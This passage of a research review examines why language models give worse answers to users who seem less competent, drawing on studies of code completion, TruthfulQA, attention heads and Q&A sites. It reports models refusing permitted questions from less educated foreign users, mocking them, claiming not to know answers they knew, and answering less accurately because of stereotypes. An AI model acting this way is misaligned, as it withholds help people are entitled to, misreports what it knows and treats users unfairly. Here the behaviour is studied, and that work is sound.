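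Quality matching does not require exact Bayesian reasoning, because a model that raises the probability of more bugs by the wrong amount after seeing one will still write more of them. Given the dispute, the percentages in the table illustrate only the direction of the effect, and those for real models will probably differ.

The last assumption is that the software samples from the distribution the model has learned, which it often doesn't. Chen and colleagues ran Codex at a temperature of 0.2, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Suppose each bug depends on a choice between one right token and one wrong one. At that temperature, the 39.9% chance of a bug after three buggy functions becomes about 11%, and the 12.0% chance after three clean functions becomes almost zero, so the gap shrinks from 28 percentage points to 11. At a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the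 most probable token, the model in the example would write no bugs, because even careless writers get most functions right.

Real errors are less evenly spread. On a difficult line, most careless writers may make the same mistake, which would make the wrong token the most probable one after careless code. At low temperatures, quality matching should therefore appear mainly on lines that these writers usually get wrong, and hardly at all on easy lines.

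*Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) compared base models with assistants made by training those models on human preferences. The assistants were consistently worse at predicting text, and further training on prediction did not fully restore the ability. The formula therefore describes base models more closely than it describes chatbots.

### Common misconceptions

Common misconceptions are a natural place to look for errors that persist at low temperature. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called a model's false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high probability on the model's training text. GPT-3's wrong answer to 1241 × 123 is a different kind of error, because it comes from failing to learn multiplication. Models that predict text better should make fewer arithmetic errors but produce more imitative falsehoods.

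Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, on subjects including health, law and superstition. They generated the models' answers at a temperature of zero. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, avoided false statements in 58% of its answers, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only "You smash a mirror", while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

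However, Lin and colleagues had dropped many questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, so the remaining questions might have been worded in some odd way that causes large models to fail. To check this, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these new questions. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores, and larger models were also less truthful in a second family that hadn't been used to choose the questions. These results make it likely that imitation caused a substantial share of the false answers.

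The scores are out of date, since later work by Wei and colleagues found that truthfulness rose again beyond a certain model size. The earlier work is still useful because it shows that a model can give a false answer because people often give it, even when the question contains no mistake. This case corresponds to the first row of the table, where the prompt provides no evidence about the writer and the error rate is still above the careful writer's.

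### Copying errors or inferring general quality

The formula specifies what a good predictor should output, but not how a network computes it. A model might copy local patterns of error, so after seeing a function that stops one step too early, it would be more likely to write another with the same error. Or it might infer a single variable for the writer's general quality, and then the same faulty function could also lead it to write an insecure password check or a wrong date in a comment.

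A beginner who asks in poor English why the sky is blue has given the model no wrong answer about the sky to copy. The poor English could make the explanation worse only if the model inferred something more general from it.

A general variable for quality would help prediction only if people who make one kind of mistake tend to make other kinds too. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (2025) repeated an earlier analysis of insecure C and C++ code on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The two analyses disagree: in one, users tended to repeat the same type of security weakness, while in the other they committed different types with similar probability. Most users who had posted weak code had done so only once, which makes either pattern hard to establish.

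*How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019) looked at 109 users who had reused code in several answers on the same site. Of these, 66 had repeatedly posted secure code and 49 insecure code, with only 6 in both groups. The small overlap shows only that these users pasted the same code again, not that they divide sharply into careful and careless people.

### Evidence for copying

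In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied copying inside language models. They gave the models texts to classify, with up to 40 worked examples in the prompt. Some prompts labelled every example correctly, while others consistently swapped the labels, so that "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", for example, were all labelled "sport". The texts came from 14 established datasets, for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and from an invented dataset of vegetables, sports and animals.

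With 40 examples, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J averaged 65.5% accuracy when the examples were labeled correctly and 37.4% when their labels were swapped. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the wrong label that the swapped examples had assigned more often as the number of examples grew, and twice as often with 40 examples as with none. Confusion alone would have spread its errors evenly over the wrong labels.

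To see where this happened, Halawi and colleagues applied the model's final decoding step to its activations at earlier layers, which gives the answer the model would have produced had it stopped there. In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were right or wrong. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the sets. After that, accuracy improved with correct examples and declined with wrong ones. The later layers partly overrode better answers that were already available. When the researchers switched off everything after layer 16, accuracy with swapped labels rose from 37.4% to 47.7%, while accuracy with correct labels fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%.

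Halawi and colleagues traced much of this to attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads in the later layers attended to the labels of similar examples and made those labels more likely. For "beet", such a head would attend to the word "sport" after each earlier vegetable. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of the total, reduced the gap between correct and wrong examples by an average of 38.9%, while removing five random heads had little effect. They had chosen the five using only the invented set, so the same heads evidently contribute to copying on quite different tasks.

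Halawi and colleagues tested whether the model had treated the swapped labels as arbitrary names, with "sport" simply a new word for vegetables. For one set of film reviews, they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". Stopping early gave better than random accuracy when the meaningful labels were swapped, but not when the labels were "A" and "B". This suggests that the ordinary meaning of the labels mattered.

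This is strong evidence of copying because it includes an intervention on the parts responsible. But more than 60% of the gap remained after the five heads were removed, and some of that may come from a different process. The prompts also contained many consistent errors, unlike a typical beginner's question. Halawi and colleagues suggest that an inexperienced programmer who always uses the wrong name for a function would give a model a similar pattern. Copying could make answers much worse in that case, but it would not explain why a biography lowers the score on a science question.

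### Evidence for an inferred writer

A toy experiment by Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, shows that predicting text can be enough to make a network represent the text's author. He generated 10,000 short articles for an imaginary encyclopedia, each by a single author. Some authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions. He trained a network to predict the articles without telling it who wrote them. After the fifth token, a linear probe of the network's state could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average for one type of author, 89% of the statements it generated were of the kind that author would make.

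Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without seeing the star ratings. One neuron predicted whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy, and fixing it at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints. A writer's competence is the same kind of hidden variable as their attitude to a product, though it is much harder to infer from the text.

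Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed truthfulness as a variable, which is closer to quality. Reliable sources on the web may share features, such as a formal style. If so, a model can group them and treat a source that is right about vaccines as likely to be right about other subjects. This is the mixture formula with truthfulness in place of *q*.

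Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, using the TruthfulQA questions. A linear probe given only Alpaca's activations for the question predicted better than chance whether the answer would be true. Its F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms, was about 65%. They interpreted this as a sign that the model had inferred a truthful or untruthful persona, but acknowledged that the probe might equally have detected a false assumption in the question. In that case, the result would not be evidence about the person asking.

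In their second, more informative test, they trained Alpaca further on true answers to some questions and tested it on other questions that shared no facts with the first set. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers instead reduced the share to 10%. Further training on ordinary trivia or search questions brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions did not cause the gain. Even 20 true answers in the prompt, with no further training, raised truthfulness substantially.

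A general tendency towards truth would explain this, but so would a habit of answering "no". Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 30.7%, so it was evidently easier to make the model generally less truthful than to make it generally more truthful.

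TruthfulQA also offers a test in which only the prompt changes. According to Andreas, GPT-3 was truthful about 38% of the time after a neutral prompt, 58% after one that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and less than 20% after one full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained facts about the test questions, so copying a particular error from the prompt cannot explain the differences.

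Yet Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as truthful, and found that the choice of prompt had no significant effect on how often GPT-3's answers were both true and informative. With the best prompt, only 21% were both. The prompts appear to have changed how readily GPT-3 made false claims without much changing how often it gave useful correct answers. Full quality matching would require worse prompts to make those answers rarer too.

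Joshi and colleagues examined the mechanism more closely in a small model trained on artificial arithmetic. Each operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 could give a true answer of 5 or a false answer of 1. Each equation began with the name of the source that produced it. When the training data contained one group of generally reliable sources and another of generally unreliable ones, the model predicted that a source that had been right about three operators would be right about a fourth. When each source was reliable about different operators, this pattern did not hold, and the model even predicted false answers from the source that had been right most often.

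Probes on this arithmetic model could recover both the true and the false answer before it produced either, and they found the true one with at least 91.9% accuracy even for unreliable sources. The model had apparently computed both answers and then selected one according to the source. The chess model Maia-2 seems to do something similar, since it retains knowledge of good moves when it plays as a weak player. But neither the arithmetic model nor Andreas's network had to judge a person's competence from their prose, because the arithmetic model received the name of each source, and Andreas's network inferred the opinions of authors who were all equally competent.

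More recent experiments provide less direct evidence. Zhou and colleagues found in 2026 that models matched a prompt's rhetorical quality without copying its misspellings. Copying surface errors does not easily explain this, so the finding suggests that models make a more general inference, at least about style. In a 2025 experiment by Guo and colleagues, models produced exact copies of old bugs. If those copies came from memory, the models need not have inferred anything about the writer.

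Copying is thus better established than inference of a general quality, but inference is the process that could affect ordinary questions from beginners. A direct test of inference would put one kind of mistake in the prompt and measure unrelated kinds of errors in the answer, while keeping the question and its difficulty the same.

### What the model estimates, and about whom

The best prediction depends on who is likely to be writing, so an ideal imitator has to behave as though it estimated what the writer is like, whatever goes on inside it. Both explanations of the gap therefore predict that a model will adjust to signs of competence. They disagree about what the model estimates and whose competence it concerns. The estimate might cover a habit of making one type of bug, knowledge of one subject, or general reliability. It might concern the person who wrote the prompt, or whoever the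 model expects to write the next sentence.

The narrator of a text may know more than the person it describes. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model continued that Pat correctly expected them to fall at the same rate. When the story said that Pat had never seen the demonstration before, the model wrote that Pat predicted the bowling ball would land first, then added that this was incorrect and explained why. The model attributed a beginner's mistake to Pat but still gave the reader the right answer, because the narrator knew more physics than Pat did.

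## From continuing a writer's own text to answering someone else

When Codex added a function to a file, the most likely author of the new function was whoever had written the others, so bugs in the earlier functions were evidence about the next one. But a question and its answer usually come from different people, and the one who answers often knows more. A biology teacher who gets a badly spelled question about photosynthesis can still explain photosynthesis correctly. Similarly, a good predictor of text could infer that a question's writer is careless and still predict a correct answer. The weights in the mixture formula now apply to the people who might answer, and a flawed question changes those weights only if it is evidence about who those people are.

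Imitation can therefore explain poor answers to beginners only if something links answer quality to question quality. Poor questions may have received poor answers in the training data. The model may confuse the two speakers and answer as if it were the user. Or the user may ask the model to continue the user's own draft, which is the same task Codex was given.

### Whether poor questions attract poor answers

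Question-and-answer websites are a good place to look for the first tie because developers train models on them. For example, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a code model whose training data included 11 million Stack Overflow questions, each with several answers.

In *Want a Good Answer?* (2013), Yao, Akoglu and colleagues studied 1,815,140 Stack Overflow questions from 2008 to 2011 and the 3,577,041 answers posted within a day of each question. They measured a post's quality by its score, the number of votes for it minus the number against. A question's score had a correlation of 0.45 with the average score of its answers and 0.74 with the score of its highest-scoring answer, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

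These figures depend on how one treats the many posts with few or no votes. About 40% of the questions had a score of zero. When Yao and colleagues randomly removed two thirds of the posts that scored zero and half of those that scored one, the correlation with the average answer fell to 0.23. The table shows the answer scores for this reduced set.

| Score of the question | Answers scoring below 0 | Answers scoring 6 or more |
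|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 22.2% |
| Over 100 | 2.4% | 63.1% |

Questions with high scores had many more answers with high scores. But voters marked down about 2% of answers whether the question scored zero or over 100, and a noticeably larger share only when they had marked down the question too. The correlation comes mostly from how much praise the answers received, so we can infer little from it about how many were wrong. Answers to the most unpopular questions did slightly better than answers to questions with a score of zero. Yao and colleagues suggest that some of these answers won votes by pointing out what was wrong with the question.

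Popularity probably accounts for part of the correlation. A question and its answers appear on the same page, so a page with many visitors collects more votes for both. Popular questions may also attract more answers, which makes a very high-scoring answer more likely. But votes on questions reflect more than popularity. Ravi, Pang and colleagues (2014), in *Great Question! Question Quality in Community Q&A*, found a kind of question quality that goes beyond popularity and predicted it from the questions' content with 72% accuracy.

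Better evidence comes from a study that did not rely on votes. In *Finding High-Quality Content in Social Media*, Agichtein, Castillo and colleagues (2008) had human editors grade 6,665 questions and 8,366 question-answer pairs from Yahoo! Answers, a general question-and-answer site. The editors gave a high grade to 41% of the answers to good questions and 8% of the answers to poor ones. They gave a low grade to 6% of the answers to good questions and 18% of the answers to poor ones.

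The grades reflected how well formed, readable, useful and interesting an answer was, as well as whether it was correct, so a true but dull answer could get a low grade. Roughly a quarter of the questions asked for an opinion, which may have no correct answer. The study still provides evidence for one link that the imitation explanation depends on, because the number of capitalisation errors in a question and the density of punctuation in its title were among the 20 features most useful for predicting the question's grade. A language model could learn from such data that careless typing goes with poor questions, and that poor questions go with somewhat worse answers.

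It is less clear that the asker's own record matters. Agichtein and colleagues found that the number of abuse reports against the asker was among the 20 most useful features for predicting an answer's grade. But *Predictors of high‐quality answers* examined 1,600 pairs from the same site and found no association between the asker's history and high-quality answers.

All of these are correlations between things that people chose to post. *Predictors of answer quality in online Q&A sites* comes closer to an experiment. It was a controlled field study that compared responses from several sites. Google Answers, which charged a fee, typically gave better answers than the free sites, and paying more led to better answers. According to Yao and colleagues, the question's rhetorical strategy had little effect. This is evidence against a strong link between how people word a question and the quality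 of the answers they get, although rhetorical strategy is not the same as spelling or grammar.

### Experts who answer beginners

A beginner's question can get an excellent answer if experts are willing to reply. In *Expertise Networks in Online Communities*, Zhang, Ackerman and Adamic mapped who replied to whom among 13,739 users of a Java programming forum. More than half of the users usually only asked questions, and about 13% usually only answered them. For each pair of asker and replier, Zhang and colleagues compared the number of people each had helped, a rough measure of expertise. The correlation was −0.013, so frequent helpers did not mainly talk to one another and leave beginners to answer each other.

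The most active repliers answered questions from everyone, but people who had helped few others typically did not reply to those who had helped many. Beginners therefore got answers from both experts and other beginners, while experts got answers mostly from other experts. That would make the answers to beginners worse on average, even though the overall correlation was close to zero.

How much worse a model answers beginners depends on how many of the answers it learned from were written by experts, and on some sites experts write most of them. *Gender Differences in Participation and Reward on Stack Overflow* (2018) found that the 10% of users with the highest reputation, a score users earn when others vote for their posts, wrote 68% of the site's answers but only 28% of its questions. Regular answerers also don't limit themselves to hard questions. *QDEE* (2018) found that only 3% to 10%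 of Stack Overflow users who had answered at least ten questions preferred hard ones.

Some sites deliberately send beginners to experienced people. Wikipedia, for instance, lets new editors ask a mentor questions. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) collected 42,316 of these questions from the English edition and found that 26.2% received no reply.

Beginners are also often ignored on Ethereum Stack Exchange, a site for programmers who work with the Ethereum blockchain. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (Abdelaziz, 2026) analysed all 54,637 questions posted there over ten years. Askers with a reputation below 10 accepted an answer to 19.8% of their questions, compared with 66.8% for askers with 10,000 or more. Abdelaziz warns that acceptance shows approval, not correctness. A newcomer may also solve the problem and never return to accept the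 answer.

Part of that gap comes from unanswered questions, which made up 19.0% of questions in the lowest group and 10.6% in the highest. These give a language model no poor answer to imitate. When an asker accepted an answer, the answerer had a median of 13.3 times the asker's reputation, and had the higher reputation in 75.3% of cases. How the question was written also mattered much less than who asked it. When Abdelaziz compared similar cases, none of seven features, such as length and whether the post included code, was associated with a difference of more than 5 percentage points in acceptance.

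### What uneven pairing would do to a model

The bug rates from the earlier example can show how much all this matters. Suppose careful people make an error in 5% of their answers and careless people in 40%, and that careless people write 60% of the answers to poor questions but only 30% of the answers to good ones. The expected error rates are

poor question: 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 5% = 26%

good question: 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5% = 15.5%

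A model that predicts this text well would make more errors after a poor question, even if it neither confused the speakers nor judged what the user deserves. The 10.5-point gap is the 30-point difference in the share of answers written by careless people, multiplied by the 35-point difference between the two error rates. If careless people wrote the same share of answers to both kinds of question, the gap would be zero, however bad the poor questions were.

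The gap would be smaller still if the model were unsure about the asker. Suppose half the askers are careless, and they are the ones who write the poor questions. As before, a question containing one buggy function is 8/9 likely to come from a careless writer. If the same person wrote the next function, its predicted bug rate would be 36.1%, up 13.6 points from the rate with no evidence. The predicted error rate of someone else's answer would be 24.8%, up only 4.1 points from 20.75%. In this example, the effect on someone else's answer is therefore 30% as large as the effect on the asker's own next function.

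A low temperature could remove nearly all of the remaining gap. If each error again comes down to a single choice of token, a temperature of 0.2 reduces the 26% error rate to about 0.5% and the 15.5% rate to almost zero. The link between prompt quality and answer quality would then matter mainly for questions that most of the likely answerers get wrong, which are the ones that involve common misconceptions.

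The shares of 60% and 30% are invented, and no study of these sites measured the real ones. On Yahoo! Answers, the shares of answers that editors graded as low quality differ by a similar amount, 12 points, between good and poor questions, but a low grade is not the same as an error. Answers to a single question on that site also vary a lot. Agichtein and colleagues cite a study in which 17% to 45% of the answers to particular questions were correct, while 65% to 90% of the questions had at least one good answer.

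Developers can also weaken the tie by choosing which answers to train on. In *YuLan* (2024), the language model's developers put the accepted answer first, sorted the others by score and kept at most five per question. This limit removes few bad answers if most questions have fewer than five, and the questions in Yao and colleagues' data had about two answers each. StarCoder 2's developers instead left out questions with fewer than three answers, which would have removed many that people had neglected. They also used a classifier to remove questions whose answers did not seem to match them.

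Another use of forum data avoids the tie between the quality of a question and the quality of its answers. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) reports training a preference model on 5.8 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers. A preference model learns to give the better of two texts a higher score. Both answers in a pair responded to the same question, so the model could not use the question's quality to tell them apart and had to learn what made one answer better than the other.

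### Keeping the two speakers apart

Markers in a chatbot's context show where each speaker begins. The model has to learn from training that the speakers may differ in knowledge. If it didn't learn this well, it would continue the user's message much as Codex continued a file, and it would answer a careless question carelessly even if experts had answered every question in the training data.

Claude may have failed in this way when it answered the question about amniotic eggs in the user's own style, since the first-person biography came immediately before the question. But GPT-3 kept a character's mistake about falling objects separate from what the narrator knew, and the models that Zhou and colleagues tested did not copy the user's misspellings. A model that had completely lost track of who was speaking should have misspelled words too.

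Research on models' internal activations also suggests that they represent who is speaking. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many simpler features, to compare text that a model wrote as its usual assistant, in an assigned role, and as a character in a story. A core of features associated with the assistant remained in the assigned roles but not in the story characters.

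The separation was not perfect. Danilov and colleagues found a state they call Immersive Simulation Mode, which distinguishes role-play and stories from the assistant's ordinary writing. The assistant could sometimes enter this state, or slowly drift into it, with no role assigned. A model that can drift into a character might also drift towards the user's voice, but this is speculation. The experiment used emotional messages and compared the model's different voices with each other, not with the user's.

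Style carries over from one speaker to the other. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) compared open-source models' replies with the preceding conversations. On various measures of style, the replies almost always matched their own conversation more closely than a random control did.

A good predictor of conversation should match the other speaker's style to some extent, because people also adopt each other's way of speaking. It can do this without confusing the speakers. But the models often matched the conversation more closely than human replies did, and the pattern across types of word was very different from the human one. Human habits in the training data do not easily explain the extra matching. One possible cause is the copying heads that Halawi and colleagues found, if those heads repeat earlier text no matter who wrote it. These results make the second tie plausible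 for wording but leave it open for accuracy, because a reply can match the user's style without containing any of the user's mistakes.

### Extending or editing the user's own text

When a user asks a model to finish a function or add a paragraph to an essay, the new text should read as if the same person had written it. The user wants the same variable names and tone, but not the same bugs or false claims. Next-token prediction trains a model to continue both the style and the mistakes, since both tend to persist in a writer's text.

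A model that continues a user's text can match its quality, but only if it treats a mistake as a sign that more will follow. The models that Dinh and colleagues tested usually did not, since most of their completions stayed the same when the text contained a wrong operator.

A model may be less likely to imitate the quality of existing text when asked to edit it than when asked to extend it. Guo and colleagues point out that a project's revision history can contain both buggy code and its later correction. These histories pair worse text with better text, often on the same subject and by the same writer. A model trained on such pairs could respond to "fix this function" by improving the code, but to "finish this function" by adding more code of the same quality. If so, a beginner with a faulty program would do better to ask for a correction before asking for the next function. None of the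 experiments on buggy code described so far compared the two requests directly.

This third tie is the strongest where it applies, but it does not apply to a science question with four options, and it may be uncommon among people who use a model to learn. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), people used an AI assistant while taking a test. Novices and intermediates consulted it mainly when they were unsure of an answer or a question. Experts mostly used it to check their own answers, and were more likely to notice when the assistant had made something up.

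### What each account predicts

Three explanations of the gap need to be distinguished from each other and from information loss. A model could copy the mistakes in its context. It could infer the quality of the writer, and that estimate could affect its answer through one of the three ties. Or it could estimate the user's competence and adjust its answer as an assistant accordingly.

In the table, "flawed text" contains misspellings as well as bugs or false statements, and a "drop" is a loss of accuracy compared with the same request written carefully by an expert. Where cells in the same row share a letter, those accounts predict the same result, so we can't use that result to choose between them.

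| Test | Copying | Inferred writer quality | User-competence estimate | Information loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user says that a third person wrote the flawed text | Full drop (A) | Smaller drop (B) | Smaller drop (B) | Full drop (A) |
| An expert writes sloppily | Drop (A) | Drop (A) | Little or no drop | Drop (A) |
| A beginner writes cleanly | No drop (A) | Drop (B) | Drop (B) | No drop (A) |
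| A base model replaces the assistant | Drop remains (A) | Drop remains (A) | Drop shrinks | Drop remains (A) |
| Researchers change the internal estimate of the user but not the text | No change (A) | No change (A) | Accuracy changes | No change (A) |

Some of these predictions depend on further assumptions. If the model cannot track who wrote what, attributing the flawed text to a third person would make no difference, and the account based on inferred writer quality would also predict the full drop. A base model might also have learned from its training text that people give beginners worse answers. The account based on estimated user competence would then predict a drop in base models too. And if the model uses one internal estimate for both the writer and the user, changing it would affect accuracy under both accounts, as expected if the user-competence estimate is a product of imitation.

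An experiment needs to state the user's level of knowledge in the prompt, so that a beginner who writes cleanly is still recognisable as a beginner. In the study of test-takers, novices often copied the exam questions word for word, although the instructions told them not to. Their queries were longer than the experts', contained more jargon and appeared to show more expertise. None of the four accounts predicts that a model would treat the novices worse if it saw only those queries.

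Copying and information loss predict the same result in every row, so accuracy on these five tests cannot distinguish between them. The kind of mistake the model makes can, because copying should produce errors like those in the prompt, while a misunderstood request should produce a sensible answer to the wrong question. Researchers could also keep the question free of mistakes and put them elsewhere in the prompt, in which case only copying would predict a drop in accuracy.

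## Changing how a prompt is written and what it says about the user

Some experiments change what the prompt says about the user, and others change how well the prompt is written. Ideally, each would change only one, but several change both. Some also give the model the same question every time, which rules out lost information as the reason for a worse answer. Lost information is always a possible reason when the question itself is badly written.

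### Biographies in broken English

Poole-Dayan and colleagues put their biographies before questions from TruthfulQA as well as the science questions from SciQ. In their main experiment, the invented users differed in education and English. Dr Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston, writes standard English. Dr Anika Patel has a doctorate in astrophysics but writes "my English, not so perfect, yes?" Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'". Alexei is the villager who writes broken English.

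Neither of the less educated users writes standard English, so either their schooling or their prose could explain a drop in accuracy after their biographies. Patel's biography is more informative because she is an expert who writes badly. If accuracy depended on the model's estimate of what the user knows, her doctorate should have prevented a drop. But on TruthfulQA, all three models scored significantly lower after the biographies of non-native speakers, a group that includes Patel, than with no biography. Claude and Llama 3 showed a similar drop on SciQ, with weaker statistical evidence.

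This is weak evidence for imitation. Claude's TruthfulQA score fell after all of these biographies, including Williams's, so Patel's English may not have caused the drop. Patel also tells the model that her English is poor, and a model that has absorbed native speakers' prejudice might underrate her knowledge despite her doctorate.

The matched pairs of biographies differ only in schooling, so they come closer to changing what the prompt says about the user without changing how it is written. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

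| Model and questions | No biography | American, educated | American, less educated | Iranian, educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
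| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

Text quality poorly explains Claude's scores after the two Iranian biographies, since the wording barely changed. The scores fit both the user-competence account and the broader form of imitation, in which a statement about schooling is evidence of what the writer would say next. But neither account alone predicts that little schooling would matter ten times as much for an Iranian as for an American on the science questions. Claude seems to have reacted to a stereotype that combines being Iranian with having little schooling.

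These pairs barely affected GPT-4, but its SciQ score fell from 96.2% to between 93.1% and 94.1% when the prompt included another set of biographies, of less educated users from the United States, Iran and China.

Llama 3's scores fit neither explanation. It did worse on SciQ after the educated American's biography than after the less educated American's, and its best TruthfulQA score came after the less educated Iranian's. Its SciQ score also didn't drop after short biographies that Poole-Dayan and colleagues adapted from those of real doctoral students, ranging from 89.1% to 90.8%. That makes a robustness failure more likely, perhaps caused by the hobbies in the matched biographies.

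The doctoral students' biographies allow a stricter comparison, because each has two versions that differ only in the name. Averaged over the three countries, Claude scored 79.5% on TruthfulQA with a man's name and 77.4% with a woman's. Neither prose quality nor information loss can explain this gap. Claude's answers evidently depended a little on who seemed to be asking, although a name is evidence of the user's sex, not competence.

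The effect of nationality is harder to isolate. Claude scored 92.9% on SciQ after the biography of Farhad, a doctoral student in Tehran, compared with 95.2% for his American counterpart and 95.7% for his Chinese one. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues kept the original grammar and typos in the biographies. Farhad introduces himself as "an PhD student", while the American and Chinese examples they print contain no such errors. Farhad's slightly lower score could therefore come from his nationality, his English or both.

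### Refusals and mocking replies

Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreigners, but only 3.8% from educated foreigners. It refused 3.0% from less educated Americans, slightly fewer than when the prompt included no biography. If a low estimate of the user's knowledge were enough to cause refusals, less educated Americans should have received more of them too.

Refusals may explain much of Claude's drop in accuracy. Poole-Dayan and colleagues list scores for five biographies of less educated Iranian and Chinese users, which lowered Claude's accuracy on the two sets of questions by an average of 11.2 percentage points. Claude's refusals to less educated foreigners in general, including Alexei, rose by 7.3 points. If Claude would otherwise have answered all of those extra refused questions correctly, refusals account for about two thirds of the drop. The true share is probably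 lower, but wrong answers are likely to be a smaller part of the problem than they seem from the accuracy figures alone.

Some refusals look like suspicion. Claude told other users which radioactive process nuclear power plants use, but told a less educated Iranian that giving such information would be illegal and unethical. It also avoided topics such as reproductive anatomy, drugs, Judaism and the 9/11 attacks with less educated users from Iran or Russia. Such a user would not cite the law as a reason for refusing, so Claude was not imitating him. It may have been estimating what he might do with the answer rather than how much he knows.

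The mocking replies fit imitation better. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users. This figure appears to be a share of the refusals, which they annotated by hand, not of all responses. If the share was the same for Americans and foreigners, such language appeared in about 1.3% of all replies to less educated Americans and 4.8% of those to less educated foreigners. They found it less than 1% of the time for educated users and for the other two models.

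Claude began some of these replies with a stage direction, "\*speaks in simple, broken English\*", and in one it described the habits of people "in my village". It was playing the user, which is much more than copying a few of the user's words. Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal whenever the model didn't choose one of the options, so even a correct reply in character might count as one.

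### Beginners described in correct English

*Who's Asking?* varies the description of the user while keeping the standard of the writing the same. Three Claude models from 2024 answered factual questions after descriptions of people with different reading levels or different degrees of authority on the subject. One question was where Jürgen Aschoff, a pioneer of research on biological rhythms, had studied medicine. For this question, the person with the lowest reading level was a young student who liked learning about famous doctors. The person with the least authority was a high-school student preparing a science fair project on biological rhythms.

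The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of the five sets of questions. PubMedQA contains questions about biomedical research that can be answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", and GPQA contains hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

| Model and questions | No description | Highest reading level | Lowest reading level | Most authority | Least authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
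| Claude 3 Sonnet, PubMedQA | 40.2 | 40.8 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 49.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, PubMedQA | 45.0 | 43.9 | 44.5 | 48.6 | 46.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, PubMedQA | 53.2 | 52.2 | 51.1 | 56.2 | 57.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, GPQA | 31.2 | 36.0 | 32.6 | 37.8 | 33.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPQA | 36.9 | 38.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 37.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPQA | 54.7 | 53.8 | 48.5 | 51.3 | 51.7 |

Claude 3 Sonnet scored almost ten points lower on the biomedical questions after user descriptions with the lowest reading level than after those with the highest. The descriptions contained no mistakes to copy and the questions stayed the same, which suggests that the model was reacting to the user rather than to bad prose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score also dropped on GPQA, but by less.

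Among the descriptions of authority, however, Claude 3 Sonnet scored higher on the biomedical questions when the user was described as a high-school student with a project than as a senior expert. If the model gave worse answers to anyone it judged to know little, it should have done so for both kinds of beginner. One difference is that the student with a project has an obvious reason to ask the question.

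The descriptions can also reveal part of the answer. In the Aschoff example, the person with the highest reading level is studying research in mid-twentieth-century Germany, which narrows down the possible universities. Models may therefore answer experts better partly because the experts' descriptions contain more useful information.

*Who's Asking?* also sorted 2,000 cases in which a description of someone with unrelated interests changed whether the model answered correctly. In 868 cases, the model claimed not to know an answer that it had been able to give. It imitated the user in an obvious way, by taking on their identity, in only 35 cases (under 2%). For example, after the description of an orthodontist, a model said that, as an orthodontist, it knew about dentistry and couldn't answer a question about a river. But most of these users were not beginners, and a model could imitate a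 person's ignorance without claiming to be that person.

An unrelated description generally affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1 less than Claude 3 Sonnet. A short system prompt, an instruction that the developer gives before the conversation starts, also helped. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be objective and accurate reduced the effect of an unrelated description on one set of questions from 22% of the original accuracy to 0.3%. *Who's Asking?* tested the different reading levels only on the Claude models, so it doesn't show whether Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, answer apparent beginners less accurately.

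### Changing the label but not the writing

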